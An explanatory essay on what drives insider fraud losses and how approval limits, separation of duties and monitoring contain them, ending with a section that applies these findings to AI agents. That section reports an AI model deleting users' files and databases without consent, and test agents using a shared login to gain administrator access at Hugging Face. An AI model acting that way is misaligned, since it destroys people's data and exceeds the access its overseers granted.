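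One likely reason is how the cases were selected. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that victims may not take small losses to court. A three-month fraud would then reach the Secret Service files mainly if it was unusually large, while a long fraud could reach them with modest monthly thefts. This would raise the average loss for short frauds in the sample and make duration seem less important. The ACFE's sample is probably less affected, because an examiner's largest case may still be small and unprosecuted.

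Cummings and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call "low and slow". Organisations caught people who took large amounts quickly, but often missed those who took small amounts for years. The long frauds involved an average of 58 thefts each, excluding one case with 756, or 132 including it. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on few cases, since these averages imply that the researchers knew the number of thefts in only nine or ten of the long frauds.

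The comparison is also very imprecise because average losses depend heavily on a few large frauds, and the study's largest was evidently left out. Even if the longer half contained 40 cases, an average of $479,000 would total only $19 million, less than the $28 million lost in that one fraud. If it had been included among about 25 long frauds, their average would have been roughly four times that of the short ones. The researchers say the data show no definitive correlation between duration and loss.

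A much larger dataset also links slower discovery to larger losses. Curti and Mihov (2020), in *Catch the Thief!*, analysed 17.5 million fraud losses that 38 large US banking groups had to report to the Federal Reserve. The data run from 2000 to 2016 and include frauds too small to reach an examiner's list of largest cases. Frauds involving bank employees or other insiders took an average of 33 days to discover when every fraud counted equally, but 172 days when each was weighted by its loss. The second average can exceed the first only if larger frauds tend to take longer to discover. For example, if a bank discovers a $1,000 fraud after 10 days and a $9,000 fraud after 110 days, the simple average is 60 days and the loss-weighted average is 100.

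### How much weight each factor deserves

Authority very probably matters on its own. It was still related to loss after the Canadian study allowed for collusion, gender and education, and managers' frauds also cost more in cases from the Secret Service. The size of the effect is less certain. The 9.5-fold gap in losses between executives and employees partly reflects executives' frauds lasting longer, which should count as an effect of authority. But it also includes amounts misstated in the accounts, which may never have been stolen.

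The evidence that tenure matters on its own is much weaker. Tenure still had some relation to losses in the small nonprofit sample and among people of the same rank in the ACFE data, but Timofeyev found none in a large sample of corruption cases. Long-serving staff may cause larger losses mostly because they have had more time to steal.

Time to detection clearly matters, because the perpetrator can keep stealing while a fraud lasts. But authority may be one reason a fraud lasts, so time is not a separate cause of loss from authority. Collusion deserves more attention than tenure because it is strongly related to loss and seems to overlap little with the other factors.

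A rough estimate of a typical loss should therefore multiply the monthly rate for the perpetrator's rank by the expected duration, without a further multiplier for tenure. For an executive whose fraud lasts three years, this gives $20,700 × 36, or about $745,000, assuming the monthly loss stays constant. The rate for three or more perpetrators can't be applied on top of this, because the executives' rate already includes frauds with accomplices.

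## The largest losses and what sets the ceiling

At the typical monthly rate, a three-year fraud by an executive costs about $745,000. But an executive who can release a $20 million payment without anyone else's approval could cost the company that much in an afternoon. That loss is closer to the harm ceiling, the most harm an insider could do before someone stops them. An organisation needs to know typical losses to budget for fraud, and the ceiling to judge whether it would survive the worst case.

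The ACFE's survey is a reasonable source for typical losses but a poor one for the largest. It describes most groups of cases by their median loss, which stays the same however large the biggest losses are. It also reduces the largest losses before calculating any mean or total.

### What winsorizing does to the largest losses

The ACFE doesn't publish the 97.5th percentile, the value it gives to every larger loss, but its other figures put a limit on it. The quartiles, and the fact that one fraud in five cost at least $1 million, imply that the other 97.5% of cases contribute at least $237,000 to the overall mean of $1,457,000. The rest of the mean must come from the top 2.5%, so the value they share is at most

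($1,457,000 − $237,000) / 0.025 ≈ $49 million

A $7 billion fraud would therefore count as $49 million or less. The ACFE trims the survey's $3.4 billion total in the same way, so readers can't tell how much the 2,402 frauds cost altogether.

Trimming probably affects owners and executives most, because they cause more of the very large losses. This may help explain why their mean loss ($4.2 million) is only 4.7 times that of employees ($890,000), although the medians differ about ninefold. Without trimming, lognormal curves fitted to each group's quartiles would give means of about $14 million and $1.3 million, an 11-fold difference. Counting every loss above $36 million as $36 million, a cap chosen to reproduce the executives' mean, lowers these to $4.2 million and $850,000. Only the employees' mean is therefore a real test, and it is close to the published figure.

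However, a single cap of $36 million doesn't fit the whole survey. Given the quartiles for financial statement fraud, that cap would make the category's mean at most $10.5 million, but the published mean is $13.9 million. The ACFE may instead have trimmed each group at its own 97.5th percentile. In that case, the means are close together mainly because some employees also cause very large losses.

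### How heavy the tail could be

The executives' quartiles of $96,000 and $3.2 million allow a rough estimate of what lies above them. On a lognormal curve, the quartiles are 1.349 standard deviations apart, so the spread in natural logarithms is

ln($3,200,000 / $96,000) / 1.349 ≈ 2.6

The 97.5th percentile lies 1.96 standard deviations above the median, at $475,000 × e^(1.96 × 2.6), or about $77 million. One executive fraud in 40 would cost at least that much, which is more than 160 times the median.

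This estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Another common choice for large losses is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding an amount falls by the same factor each time the amount doubles. If it applies to the most expensive quarter of executives' frauds, then

P(loss > x) = 0.25 × ($3.2 million / x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The table shows how much the choice matters.

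| Curve for executives' losses | 97.5th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, spread 2.6 | $77 million | $200 million | $1.5 billion |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | $22 million | $47 million | $320 million |
| Power law, α = 0.8 | $57 million | $180 million | $3.2 billion |
| Power law, α = 0.65 | $111 million | $450 million | $16 billion |

All four curves roughly agree with the published quartiles, but they differ fivefold at the 97.5th percentile and about 50-fold at the 99.9th. The survey has only 333 owner and executive frauds with a known loss, so about eight would fall above the 97.5th percentile and, in most editions, none above the 99.9th.

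The published means give conflicting evidence on whether the lognormal curve fits. If the ACFE trimmed executives' losses at the group's own 97.5th percentile, the curve implies a mean of $5.6 million, a third more than the published $4.2 million. The same method applied to all cases gives about $1 million, a third less than the published $1.46 million. The curve seems to overstate large losses among executives but understate them across the whole survey.

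### Evidence from banks

Banks have better data on large losses because regulators have required them to hold capital against operational risk, which includes fraud, errors and failed systems. *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) analysed more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks. It found tail indices between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight lines of business, according to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024). Six were below 1, two of them significantly so. For detected frauds in companies, Chen and Wang cite an index of 0.65 from *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2022).

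If the tail index is 1 or less, the mean loss is infinite. The average of observed losses then never settles as cases accumulate, because eventually a new case is large enough to raise it again. Chen and Wang accept that no bank can lose an infinite amount, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better than others and that imposing an upper limit on losses can give unstable or misleading results.

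For a single organisation, though, the ceiling on losses matters most. If losses follow a power law with an index α below 1, up to a ceiling C far above the typical loss, the mean loss grows roughly in proportion to C^(1−α). With an index of 0.65, a tenfold higher ceiling makes the average loss about 2.2 times as large, even though the median hardly changes. An organisation that underestimates its ceiling would therefore also underestimate its average loss from fraud.

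The evidence for such heavy tails is weaker than these indices suggest. de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan (2007), in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, examined one year of losses above €10,000 at six large international banks. They plotted the share of losses above each amount on logarithmic scales, where a power law appears as a straight line. Many of the plots were straight, and some implied an infinite mean. But standard methods make the tail look too heavy in small samples, and de Fontnouvelle and colleagues got more plausible estimates after correcting for this. They also couldn't formally reject a lognormal curve, so even detailed bank data didn't show which kind of curve in the table is right.

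Under one regulatory approach, a bank had to hold enough capital to cover its losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) warns that the required capital can swing from year to year just because the bank switches to a different family of curves to model the size of its losses.

None of these indices measures internal fraud alone. The bank figures combine it with other losses, and Cheynel and colleagues used data on misstated accounts. Research specific to internal fraud in banks is scarce. Paredes and Vega believed that their model in *An internal fraud model for operational losses in retail banking* (2020) was the first quantitative one, and they had to use simulated losses that imitate the totals in an industry database. Bank data therefore support the view that losses are heavy-tailed, but they don't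 show how much a particular insider could cost a bank. That depends on what that person can access, which is easier to see in individual cases.

### Three extreme cases

Nick Leeson at Barings, Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and Sam Bankman-Fried at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX held very different ranks, but they caused some of the largest losses on record.

| | Leeson | Kerviel | Bankman-Fried |
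|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Manager of a small subsidiary | Junior trader | Founder and chief executive |
| Time with the organisation at discovery | Over 5 years | Over 7 years | About 3½ years |
| Formal limit | No unhedged positions overnight | €125 million for his whole desk | No fixed amount, but customers' money was not FTX's to spend |
| Time to detection | About 32 months | Over 2 years | About 3 years |
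| Loss | £827 million | €4.9 billion | About $11 billion |

Leeson joined Barings, a British merchant bank, in 1989 and worked on settling trades, which means completing the payments and records after a deal. In 1992 the bank sent him to Singapore, where he ran both the trading on the exchange floor and the office that settled the trades. His job was to carry out clients' orders and to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Trading on these differences involves little risk when done properly, because the trader buys on one exchange and sells on the other.

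Instead, he bet on the direction of Japanese markets and hid the losses in an account numbered 88888. Because he also controlled the settlement records, he could make the account look harmless to staff in London, and the bank kept sending him cash for deposits at the exchanges. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision held an inquiry and traced how the hidden loss grew.

| Date | Cumulative loss in account 88888 |
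|---|---|
| End of 1992 | £2 million |
| End of 1993 | £23 million |
| End of 1994 | £208 million |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million |

Three-quarters of the Barings loss arose in the last two months of the fraud. The loss averaged about £26 million a month over the whole fraud, but more than ten times that in the final two months. Projecting the loss rate at the end of 1993 forward would have given a final loss of less than £50 million. The actual loss exceeded the bank's capital, and the Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1.

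Kerviel had even less formal authority. He joined Société Générale in 2000 in a department that processed and checked traders' deals, and became a trader in 2005. He was supposed to hold positions that nearly cancelled each other out, so that price movements would cost the bank little. Instead, he made real bets on one side and entered fictitious trades on the other, so the bank's systems showed a small net risk. When colleagues asked about a trade, he cancelled it or produced a forged email. He knew when the checks took place from his years in the processing department.

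Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorised trades at Société Générale began in 2005, but the position that caused the loss was less than three weeks old when the bank discovered it. In January 2008, he bought about €49 billion of futures on European share indices, nearly 400 times the limit for his whole desk and more than the bank's own market value. The bank sold the position over three days in a falling market and lost €6.4 billion. His hidden gains of about €1.5 billion from 2007 reduced the net loss to €4.9 billion.

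That is about $7 billion at the exchange rate of the time, twice the $3.4 billion total for all 2,402 cases in the 2026 survey. The ACFE trimmed that total, so the true one could be much higher, but adjusting Kerviel's loss for inflation would also increase it considerably.

ASIS International counts Bankman-Fried among occupational fraudsters too. He controlled both FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that held an account at the exchange. FTX automatically closed other customers' positions when their losses used up their deposits. Its software exempted Alameda from this rule and let it run a negative balance, in effect borrowing other customers' money. Witnesses at his trial put Alameda's credit line at $65 billion. Unlike Leeson and Kerviel, who had to deceive the people who enforced their limits, Bankman-Fried could have the limit removed.

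FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw money it no longer had. At his sentencing in 2024, the judge found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. These figures depend on when the losses are measured, because cryptocurrency prices later rose and the bankruptcy estate could repay customers the dollar value of their balances at the time of the collapse.

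These cases are famous because the losses were so large, so they can't be used to estimate how often such losses occur. They do show that rank doesn't reliably predict how large a loss can get. The ACFE would probably have classed Kerviel as an employee, the rank with a median loss of $50,000. The most he could lose depended on the size of the trades that the bank's systems accepted from him, not on the formal €125 million limit.

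### Losses beyond the assets at hand

A cashier can't steal more than the cash in the till, but a trader can lose more than the bank has given him. Someone who buys a futures contract agrees to a price now for a later purchase and at first pays only a deposit, often around a tenth of the contract's value or less. The loss depends on the full value:

loss = size of position × fall in price

If the required deposit is 10%, a bank can take a €1 billion position with €100 million. If the price then falls by 13%, roughly the percentage Société Générale lost on Kerviel's position, the bank loses €130 million. That uses up the deposit, and the bank owes another €30 million.

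Trading is only one way to create such debts. A finance director who can sign loan agreements or guarantees may be able to commit a company to pay more than it owns. In these cases, the ceiling on losses depends on how much credit outsiders will give the organisation and how soon they ask for their money. At Barings, the exchanges demanded more cash as the market fell, and the fraud could continue only while the bank's London office was able and willing to send it.

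An organisation can lose money that the perpetrator never gains. Leeson and Kerviel stood to gain bonuses and keep their jobs, but neither transferred the lost money to himself. The French courts convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data, and in 2016 an appeal court reduced the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss. It is debatable whether his conduct meets the ACFE's definition, which requires personal enrichment, but this makes no difference to an organisation's survival. An estimate of the maximum loss based on what an insider could take for himself would have missed almost the entire loss at both banks.

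### Why most insiders take so little

The typical fraud is surprisingly small if insiders can do so much damage, probably because they want to avoid getting caught. A large payment attracts attention, so someone who hopes to keep both the job and the money takes modest amounts over a long time. If so, typical losses reflect how people behave under the threat of detection rather than how much their access would let them take.

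A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that an insider takes r dollars a month and that the monthly chance of discovery is

h = 4% + 4% × (r / $8,700)²

The first part, 4%, is the risk of discovery by chance, and the second part grows with the amount taken. The fraud lasts 1/h months on average, so the expected total is r/h. Taking $8,700 a month, about the typical rate in the survey, gives a monthly risk of 8% and an expected total of about $109,000. Taking half as much lowers the risk to 5% and taking twice as much raises it to 20%, but in both cases the expected total falls to $87,000. The insider therefore does best by taking $8,700 a month, whether they can reach $1 million or $100 million.

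The numbers in this example are invented to match the survey, so the match isn't evidence. The example illustrates that access to more money doesn't change a thief's best rate of stealing as long as fear of discovery is the limit. Someone with access to $10 million who planned to leave the country tomorrow would have no reason to hold back and could take all of it today, about 90 times the cautious thief's expected total.

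If this explanation is right, typical losses should depend little on how much money the organisation has. The ACFE's loss figures by number of employees fit this prediction.

| Employees | 25th percentile | Median loss | 75th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | $30,000 | $126,000 | $500,000 | $1,307,000 |
| 100–999 | $20,000 | $110,000 | $570,000 | $1,637,000 |
| 1,000–9,999 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1,456,000 |
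| 10,000 or more | $25,000 | $123,000 | $900,000 | $1,522,000 |

The largest organisations have at least 100 times as many employees as the smallest, but their median loss is almost the same. Revenue matters only slightly more. The median loss is 45% higher at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more than at those with less than $50 million.

The upper-quartile loss, however, is $900,000 at the largest organisations and $500,000 at the smallest. This suggests that the money available does limit some of the bigger frauds, since a small firm may not have $900,000 to steal.

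This test can't prove that fear of discovery keeps typical losses down, partly because small organisations' weaker controls may offset their smaller assets. Only 24% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees have a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones, and 16% carry out surprise audits, compared with 52%. Paredes and Vega include both effects in their model of bank fraud, assuming that losses rise with the volume of business and fall with spending on controls, but they do not measure the effects separately in real frauds.

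A more serious problem is that a clerk may have no more access to money at a multinational than at a small firm. Limited access would then produce the same flat medians as deterrence, and the survey has no data on access to distinguish them. Some people may also take less than either limit would allow because they only want enough to pay a debt.

The better evidence for deterrence is that people who steal keep invoices below the amount that triggers a review, and nearly nine in ten conceal the fraud in some way. Someone limited only by access would have little reason to split a payment they could approve in full. Deterrence therefore probably explains a large part of the gap between typical losses and the ceiling, though not all of it, and the gap is likely to be widest for people with broad access.

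Fear of discovery can also fade. In the model by Cheynel and colleagues, a manager who manipulates earnings doesn't know how good the company's monitor is. Each time the monitor misses the fraud, the manager becomes more confident that it is ineffective and commits a larger one. This produces a heavy tail, with a few enormous frauds among many small ones. Cheynel and colleagues found the same tail in data on misstated accounts, where frauds also grew over time as the model predicts. The model also implies that more intensive checks can increase fraud, because a manager who gets past frequent checks learns sooner that the monitor is weak.

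Fear of discovery eventually led Leeson to take larger risks. He was hiding a loss that only a large gain could erase before someone noticed. After an earthquake struck Kobe in January 1995 and Japanese shares fell, he bought more futures in the hope of a recovery. A thief can reduce the risk of discovery by slowing down, but Leeson's hidden loss would have remained even if he had stopped trading.

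## How approval limits, divided duties and monitoring hold losses down

Fear of discovery may keep most thefts small, but it didn't restrain Leeson once he had a large loss to hide. Employers therefore need other ways to limit fraud. The loss a company should expect depends on three things:

expected loss = chance of a fraud × amount taken per month × months until discovery

Approval limits and restricted access cap the amount that can be lost. An approval limit is the largest sum a person may commit without someone else's consent, and restricted access lets the person reach only some of the employer's accounts, stock or data. Separation of duties divides a transaction so that nobody can authorise, carry out and record it alone. This makes fraud less likely because an insider has to find an accomplice. Management review, surprise audits and compulsory leave shorten the time until discovery.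 They may also make fraud less likely, since people who expect a check have more reason to stay honest.

### One payment, with and without the controls

Suppose a branch manager can approve invoices of up to $10,000 and the finance director must approve anything larger. A cleaning firm sends the branch an invoice for $9,000. The purchasing department has already checked that the firm exists and added it to the list of suppliers. The manager confirms that the cleaners did the work and approves the invoice, and the accounts department pays it. At the end of the month, the finance director compares the branch's spending with its budget. Auditors sometimes visit without notice, and every year the manager must take two weeks' leave while a colleague deals with the suppliers.

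Now suppose the manager secretly owns the cleaning firm and it does no cleaning. He needs an accomplice in purchasing to get it onto the list of suppliers. They submit two $9,000 invoices a month, the most they think the budget can hide, and someone discovers the fraud after eight months. This table, with invented amounts, shows what happens when the company lacks one of the controls.

| Controls | Accomplice needed | Amount taken | Time to discovery | Loss |
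|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in place | Yes | $18,000 a month | 8 months | $144,000 |
| No reviews, surprise audits or compulsory leave | Yes | $18,000 a month | 24 months | $432,000 |
| No separation of duties | No | $18,000 a month | 8 months | $144,000 |
| No approval limit | Yes | $2,000,000 at once | 1 month | $2,000,000 |

Without reviews, the manager could also submit more invoices each month, because nobody would add them up. A limit on each payment therefore caps the total only if someone also limits or checks the number of payments. Without an approval limit, the manager could take the money in a single payment before the finance director's monthly review. Restricted access would still help. If the company kept only $50,000 in the branch's account, the manager could take no more than that at once.

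Removing the separation of duties makes this kind of fraud more likely, though it doesn't change the loss when one happens. If 2% of staff would join a fraud and they are spread at random, there is a 2% chance that the manager is one of them, and a 0.04% chance that both the manager and the purchasing officer are, which is 50 times lower. In practice the difference is smaller, because a manager can choose whom to approach or put pressure on a subordinate. The need for an accomplice doesn't stop everyone, since nearly half of the frauds in the 2026 survey involved collusion.

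### Losses with and without each control

The ACFE asked which of 18 controls each organisation had when the fraud took place. These are nine of them.

| Control | Share of cases | Median loss with control | Median loss without | Duration with control | Duration without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
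| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| External audit of the accounts | 83% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 15 months |
| Employee support programmes | 63% | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |
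| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

Separation of duties and approval limits are not among the 18 controls in the ACFE survey. The ACFE mentions separation of duties and the use of authorisations only in its closing checklist for employers. The survey therefore provides no direct evidence on two of the three ways of limiting losses.

The figures fit that explanation for the controls that should shorten frauds. Organisations with surprise audits lost about $9,300 a month, almost exactly the same as those without, so their lower total losses come entirely from shorter frauds. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for rank, shorter duration accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in losses for management review and data monitoring, and 60% for job rotation or compulsory leave.

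### Why these differences aren't effects

The main reason for doubt is that the median loss was lower with every one of the 18 controls, including some that seem unlikely to have much effect. A code of conduct apparently halves losses. It might persuade some people to behave honestly or report a colleague, but it doesn't detect false invoices, and an effect as large as that of surprise audits is hard to believe. Employee support programmes, which offer counselling for drug, family or money problems, appear to reduce losses by 36% without shortening frauds, although the ACFE states that all 18 controls were associated with faster detection.

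The differences in losses also can't all be separate effects of the controls. If each control reduced losses by the published percentage and the effects multiplied, a company that would lose $200,000 without any controls would lose less than $40 with all 18. The ACFE writes that having a control "reduced" losses by an average of 37%, but the data support only the weaker wording on its web page for the 2026 edition, that controls are "associated with" lower losses.

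Organisations that have one control tend to have others, and larger organisations tend to have more controls. Median losses hardly vary with size, so size alone can't explain the differences in loss. But organisations with many controls may also have better accountants or more independent boards, which could reduce losses too.

A control can lower the median loss without preventing any loss. Suppose that organisations without monitoring detect three frauds, costing $50,000, $150,000 and $250,000. Organisations with monitoring detect three identical frauds and two small ones, of $10,000 and $20,000, that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The median loss is $150,000 without monitoring and $50,000 with it, although monitoring did not reduce the loss from any fraud. Conversely, if a control deters small frauds completely, they never enter the survey, and the remaining cases make the control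 look useless or harmful.

Such comparisons can easily mislead. For example, the ACFE reports that employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so most whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference. Allowing for this, frauds at organisations with training were about 1.2 times as likely to come to light through an employee's tip as frauds at organisations without it.

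### An experiment with audits in Indonesia

Better evidence comes from studies in which the organisations didn't choose when to introduce a check. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a field experiment in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically worth about $8,800. Village teams bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what they had spent. They could steal by inflating receipts or claiming wages for people who had worked unpaid.

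The government's audit agency normally examined about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that they were certain to be audited. Olken assigned whole subdistricts to this group because officials in villages outside it might otherwise have expected auditors visiting a neighbouring village to come to theirs too.

After construction, engineers dug samples from each road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. Olken combined their results with local prices and wages to estimate the road's actual cost. The difference between this estimate and the reported cost was the missing spending. He also had test roads built to measure how much material is normally lost during construction.

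Missing spending averaged 27.7% in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages expecting one. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is almost a third of the first figure, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 17 points (p = 0.058). When small related projects were included, the fall was 9.1 points and statistically significant. Olken also made a stricter comparison within the groups of subdistricts he had used for the random assignment, which effectively excluded 13 of the 50 groups. In that comparison, the fall for the roads themselves was only 4.8 points and not statistically significant. He settled on about eight points, which he considered more than enough to justify the cost of the audits, according to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*.

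The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. The fall was similar whether auditors came during and after construction or only afterwards, when the engineers had already measured the road. This supports the idea that fear of discovery limits how much people take.

Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. Officials could therefore be sure of an audit and still not expect to be punished. In audited villages whose head faced an election within two years, Olken estimated missing spending at about 6%, probably because the head could lose his job over a bad audit.

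Some officials may have found other ways to benefit. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, a large increase given that only 30% of all households had such work. Auditors didn't check who got the jobs. Olken thought favouritism was probably replacing theft, though the relatives may have been more reliable workers.

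Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending raised attendance by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which could have been chance. In a later paper, *Monitoring Corruption* (2020), Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista separated the villages by whether they expected an audit. They found that the villagers' monitoring greatly reduced missing spending where there was no audit and had no effect where there was one. They argue that people take less part in monitoring when they can rely on auditors. If so, combining the two controls may achieve little more than using one.

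### Theft monitoring in restaurants

The clearest evidence from private companies concerns much smaller thefts. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants from five chains in the United States that installed software to detect theft by waiters and bartenders, such as cancelling a sale after the customer has paid in cash. The software sent managers a weekly report of thefts too obvious for the employee to explain away.

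The restaurants received the software at different times, depending on where the supplier's installation team happened to be, so Pierce and colleagues could compare the change at restaurants that had just received it with the change over the same weeks at those still waiting. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between restaurants and of any trend that affected them all. The timing was apparently unrelated to how much theft each restaurant had, although it wasn't randomised.

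Detectable theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, more than 100 times the fall in detectable theft. Either the software stopped much theft that it didn't report, or employees worked harder to sell more and earn larger tips, so the $2,975 is not an estimate of the theft prevented. The 2015 version of *Cleaning House* considers several explanations for the rise in productivity, including a sense of fairness and a belief that managers were watching more closely in general.

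Revenue would probably not have risen so much if detectable theft had fallen only because employees switched to taking the same money in ways the software couldn't detect.

Both studies found that monitoring reduces theft but doesn't end it. The reductions of 31% and 22% are smaller than the differences of 50% or more that the ACFE found for surprise audits and data monitoring. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, and neither study measured the large, carefully concealed frauds that most threaten an employer's survival.

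### How controls fail

Examiners in the 2026 survey most often named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness behind a fraud, doing so in 33% of cases. They named an override of existing controls in 19%, a lack of management review in 18%, a lack of competent people in oversight roles in 7% and missing independent checks in 4%. Where examiners blamed a lack of controls, the median loss was about $149,000, which is 43% higher than in the survey as a whole.

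These answers suggest that basic controls could have stopped many frauds, but they depend on hindsight. After a theft, an examiner can almost always think of a check that would have caught it. Nobody counts the organisations that lacked the same check and suffered no fraud. The published answers also don't include collusion, although people usually get around separation of duties by working with an accomplice. Examiners who saw two people approve each other's false payments had to choose another answer, perhaps override of controls or lack of review.

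After the fraud, 80% of victim organisations changed their controls. Of these, 37% introduced management review and another 40% changed their existing reviews. Organisations that made changes had a median loss of $120,000, against $50,000 for those that didn't. Large losses can therefore lead to more controls, which could make controls look less effective in later surveys. Almost all examiners (98%) expected the changes to be at least somewhat effective at preventing future frauds, but the survey has no follow-up data to test this.

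### Recovering the money

Controls that act before a payment matter more because victims usually don't get the money back. In the 2026 survey, 56% of victims had recovered nothing, 29% had recovered part of their loss and 15% had recovered all of it. These are shares of organisations, not of money, so a victim that recovered $5,000 of a $5 million theft is counted among the 29%. The ACFE doesn't publish recovery by size of loss.

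Only a quarter of victims sued the perpetrator, although 82% of those lawsuits ended in a settlement or a judgment for the victim. About a fifth of all victims therefore sued successfully, but 44% recovered something, so more than half of recoveries must have come about in other ways. Regulators added to some victims' losses by fining 11% of organisations that suffered asset misappropriation and 22% of those that suffered financial statement fraud.

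### Limited power and good character

The experiments give some support to the view that institutions protect themselves mainly by limiting what people can do, because they can't know people's motives. Random assignment made village officials in the two groups about equally honest on average, yet less money went missing where officials expected an audit. In the restaurants, theft fell because existing staff changed their behaviour, not because more honest people replaced them. Employers also have little ability to identify future offenders, since most perpetrators pass background checks.

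In 2013, Pierce and colleagues wrote that their findings suggested misconduct resulted primarily from management policies. In the 2015 version, they concluded more cautiously that individual ethics were not the sole cause.

The same studies suggest that most people behave fairly honestly without much monitoring. In Indonesian villages with only a 4% chance of an audit, officials could account for about 72% of the money, although the programme also paid the grant in three instalments and required villagers to approve the accounts before each of the last two. In the restaurants, detectable theft averaged $108 a week, about 0.25% of revenue, but the software reported only the most blatant cases. Some employees may have avoided stealing because they thought it was wrong, and others because they feared losing their jobs.

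In the restaurants, employees with a record of detectable theft were also more likely to leave after the software arrived, apparently by choice, and other staff worked an average of 2.25 more hours a week. These changes didn't account for the immediate fall in theft, but over several years they could make the workforce more honest. Neither study tested loyalty or social norms separately from monitoring, so we can't say which does more to prevent fraud.

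Limits on power also depend on other people's honesty. In the simple model, requiring a second person makes a fraud 50 times less likely if 2% of staff would join it, but only halves the likelihood if half of them would. Tips, which uncover more frauds than any other method, require someone to care enough to report a colleague. Separation of duties and hotlines therefore work best where most staff are honest.

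The strongest argument for limiting people's authority is that it limits the size of the worst loss. A working $10,000 limit stops a $2 million payment whatever the manager's motives, while relying on the manager's good reputation does not. But someone must have the authority to set and change the limits. At FTX, that person was Bankman-Fried, so no internal limit could protect customers from him.

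## Which parts of the human pattern apply to an AI agent

A company can give an AI agent many of the powers of a branch manager or finance director, such as approving invoices, changing suppliers' bank details or moving money between accounts. But the agent has no salary, career or freedom to lose, and some findings about human fraud depend on these.

| Factor in human fraud | Equivalent for an agent | Does the human pattern apply? |
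|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permissions, credentials and approval limits | Mostly, except for power over subordinates |
| Tenure | Accumulated permissions, less careful review, knowledge of the organisation | Only these components, and they don't need years to develop |
| Time to detection | The same quantity | Yes, but people find out in other ways |
| Collusion | Several agents acting together | Probably, though agents may be more alike than colleagues are |
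| Fear of punishment | None that an employer can rely on | No |

### Authority as permissions

In the ACFE's survey, rank roughly indicates what a person can access. An agent has no rank, but an administrator can list the accounts it can log into, the largest payment it can release and the records it can change. This makes its formal authority easier to measure than an executive's, which may depend on which colleagues are willing to refuse their requests.

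An agent doesn't need a senior role to do serious damage. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes user reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, deleted files and entire databases without consent. The reported deletions were not theft, but they show why permissions matter more than job titles, since a coding assistant with permission to delete a company's database can destroy it as easily as the head of IT can.

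Only part of the gap in losses between executives and employees is likely to apply to AI agents. Executives may cause losses faster because they have wide access, which an agent can also have. Their frauds may also last longer because employees fear reporting a superior, but an agent can't dismiss or promote anyone. An agent that also keeps the records might still avoid detection for a long time, as the accountants in the Secret Service cases did.

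An agent can also have access to more than its list of permissions shows. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing software packages. Agents had used that login to gain administrator access in June, and on 20 July staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. As with Jérôme Kerviel's trading limit at Société Générale, the formal restriction mattered less than what the systems allowed.

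### Tenure without years of service

Length of service has no single meaning for an agent. A company may use one version of a model for six months, run it in hour-long sessions and keep the agent's account open for years. None of these periods corresponds to a person's tenure, but long service may increase losses from human fraud through three things that agents can also have.

One part of the pattern that applies to AI agents is accumulated permissions. Suppose a company lets an agent read invoices in January, edit the list of suppliers in March and release payments in June. Each change may be reasonable, but together they remove the separation of duties. By June the agent can create a supplier, approve its invoice and pay it, although nobody decided that one agent should do all three.

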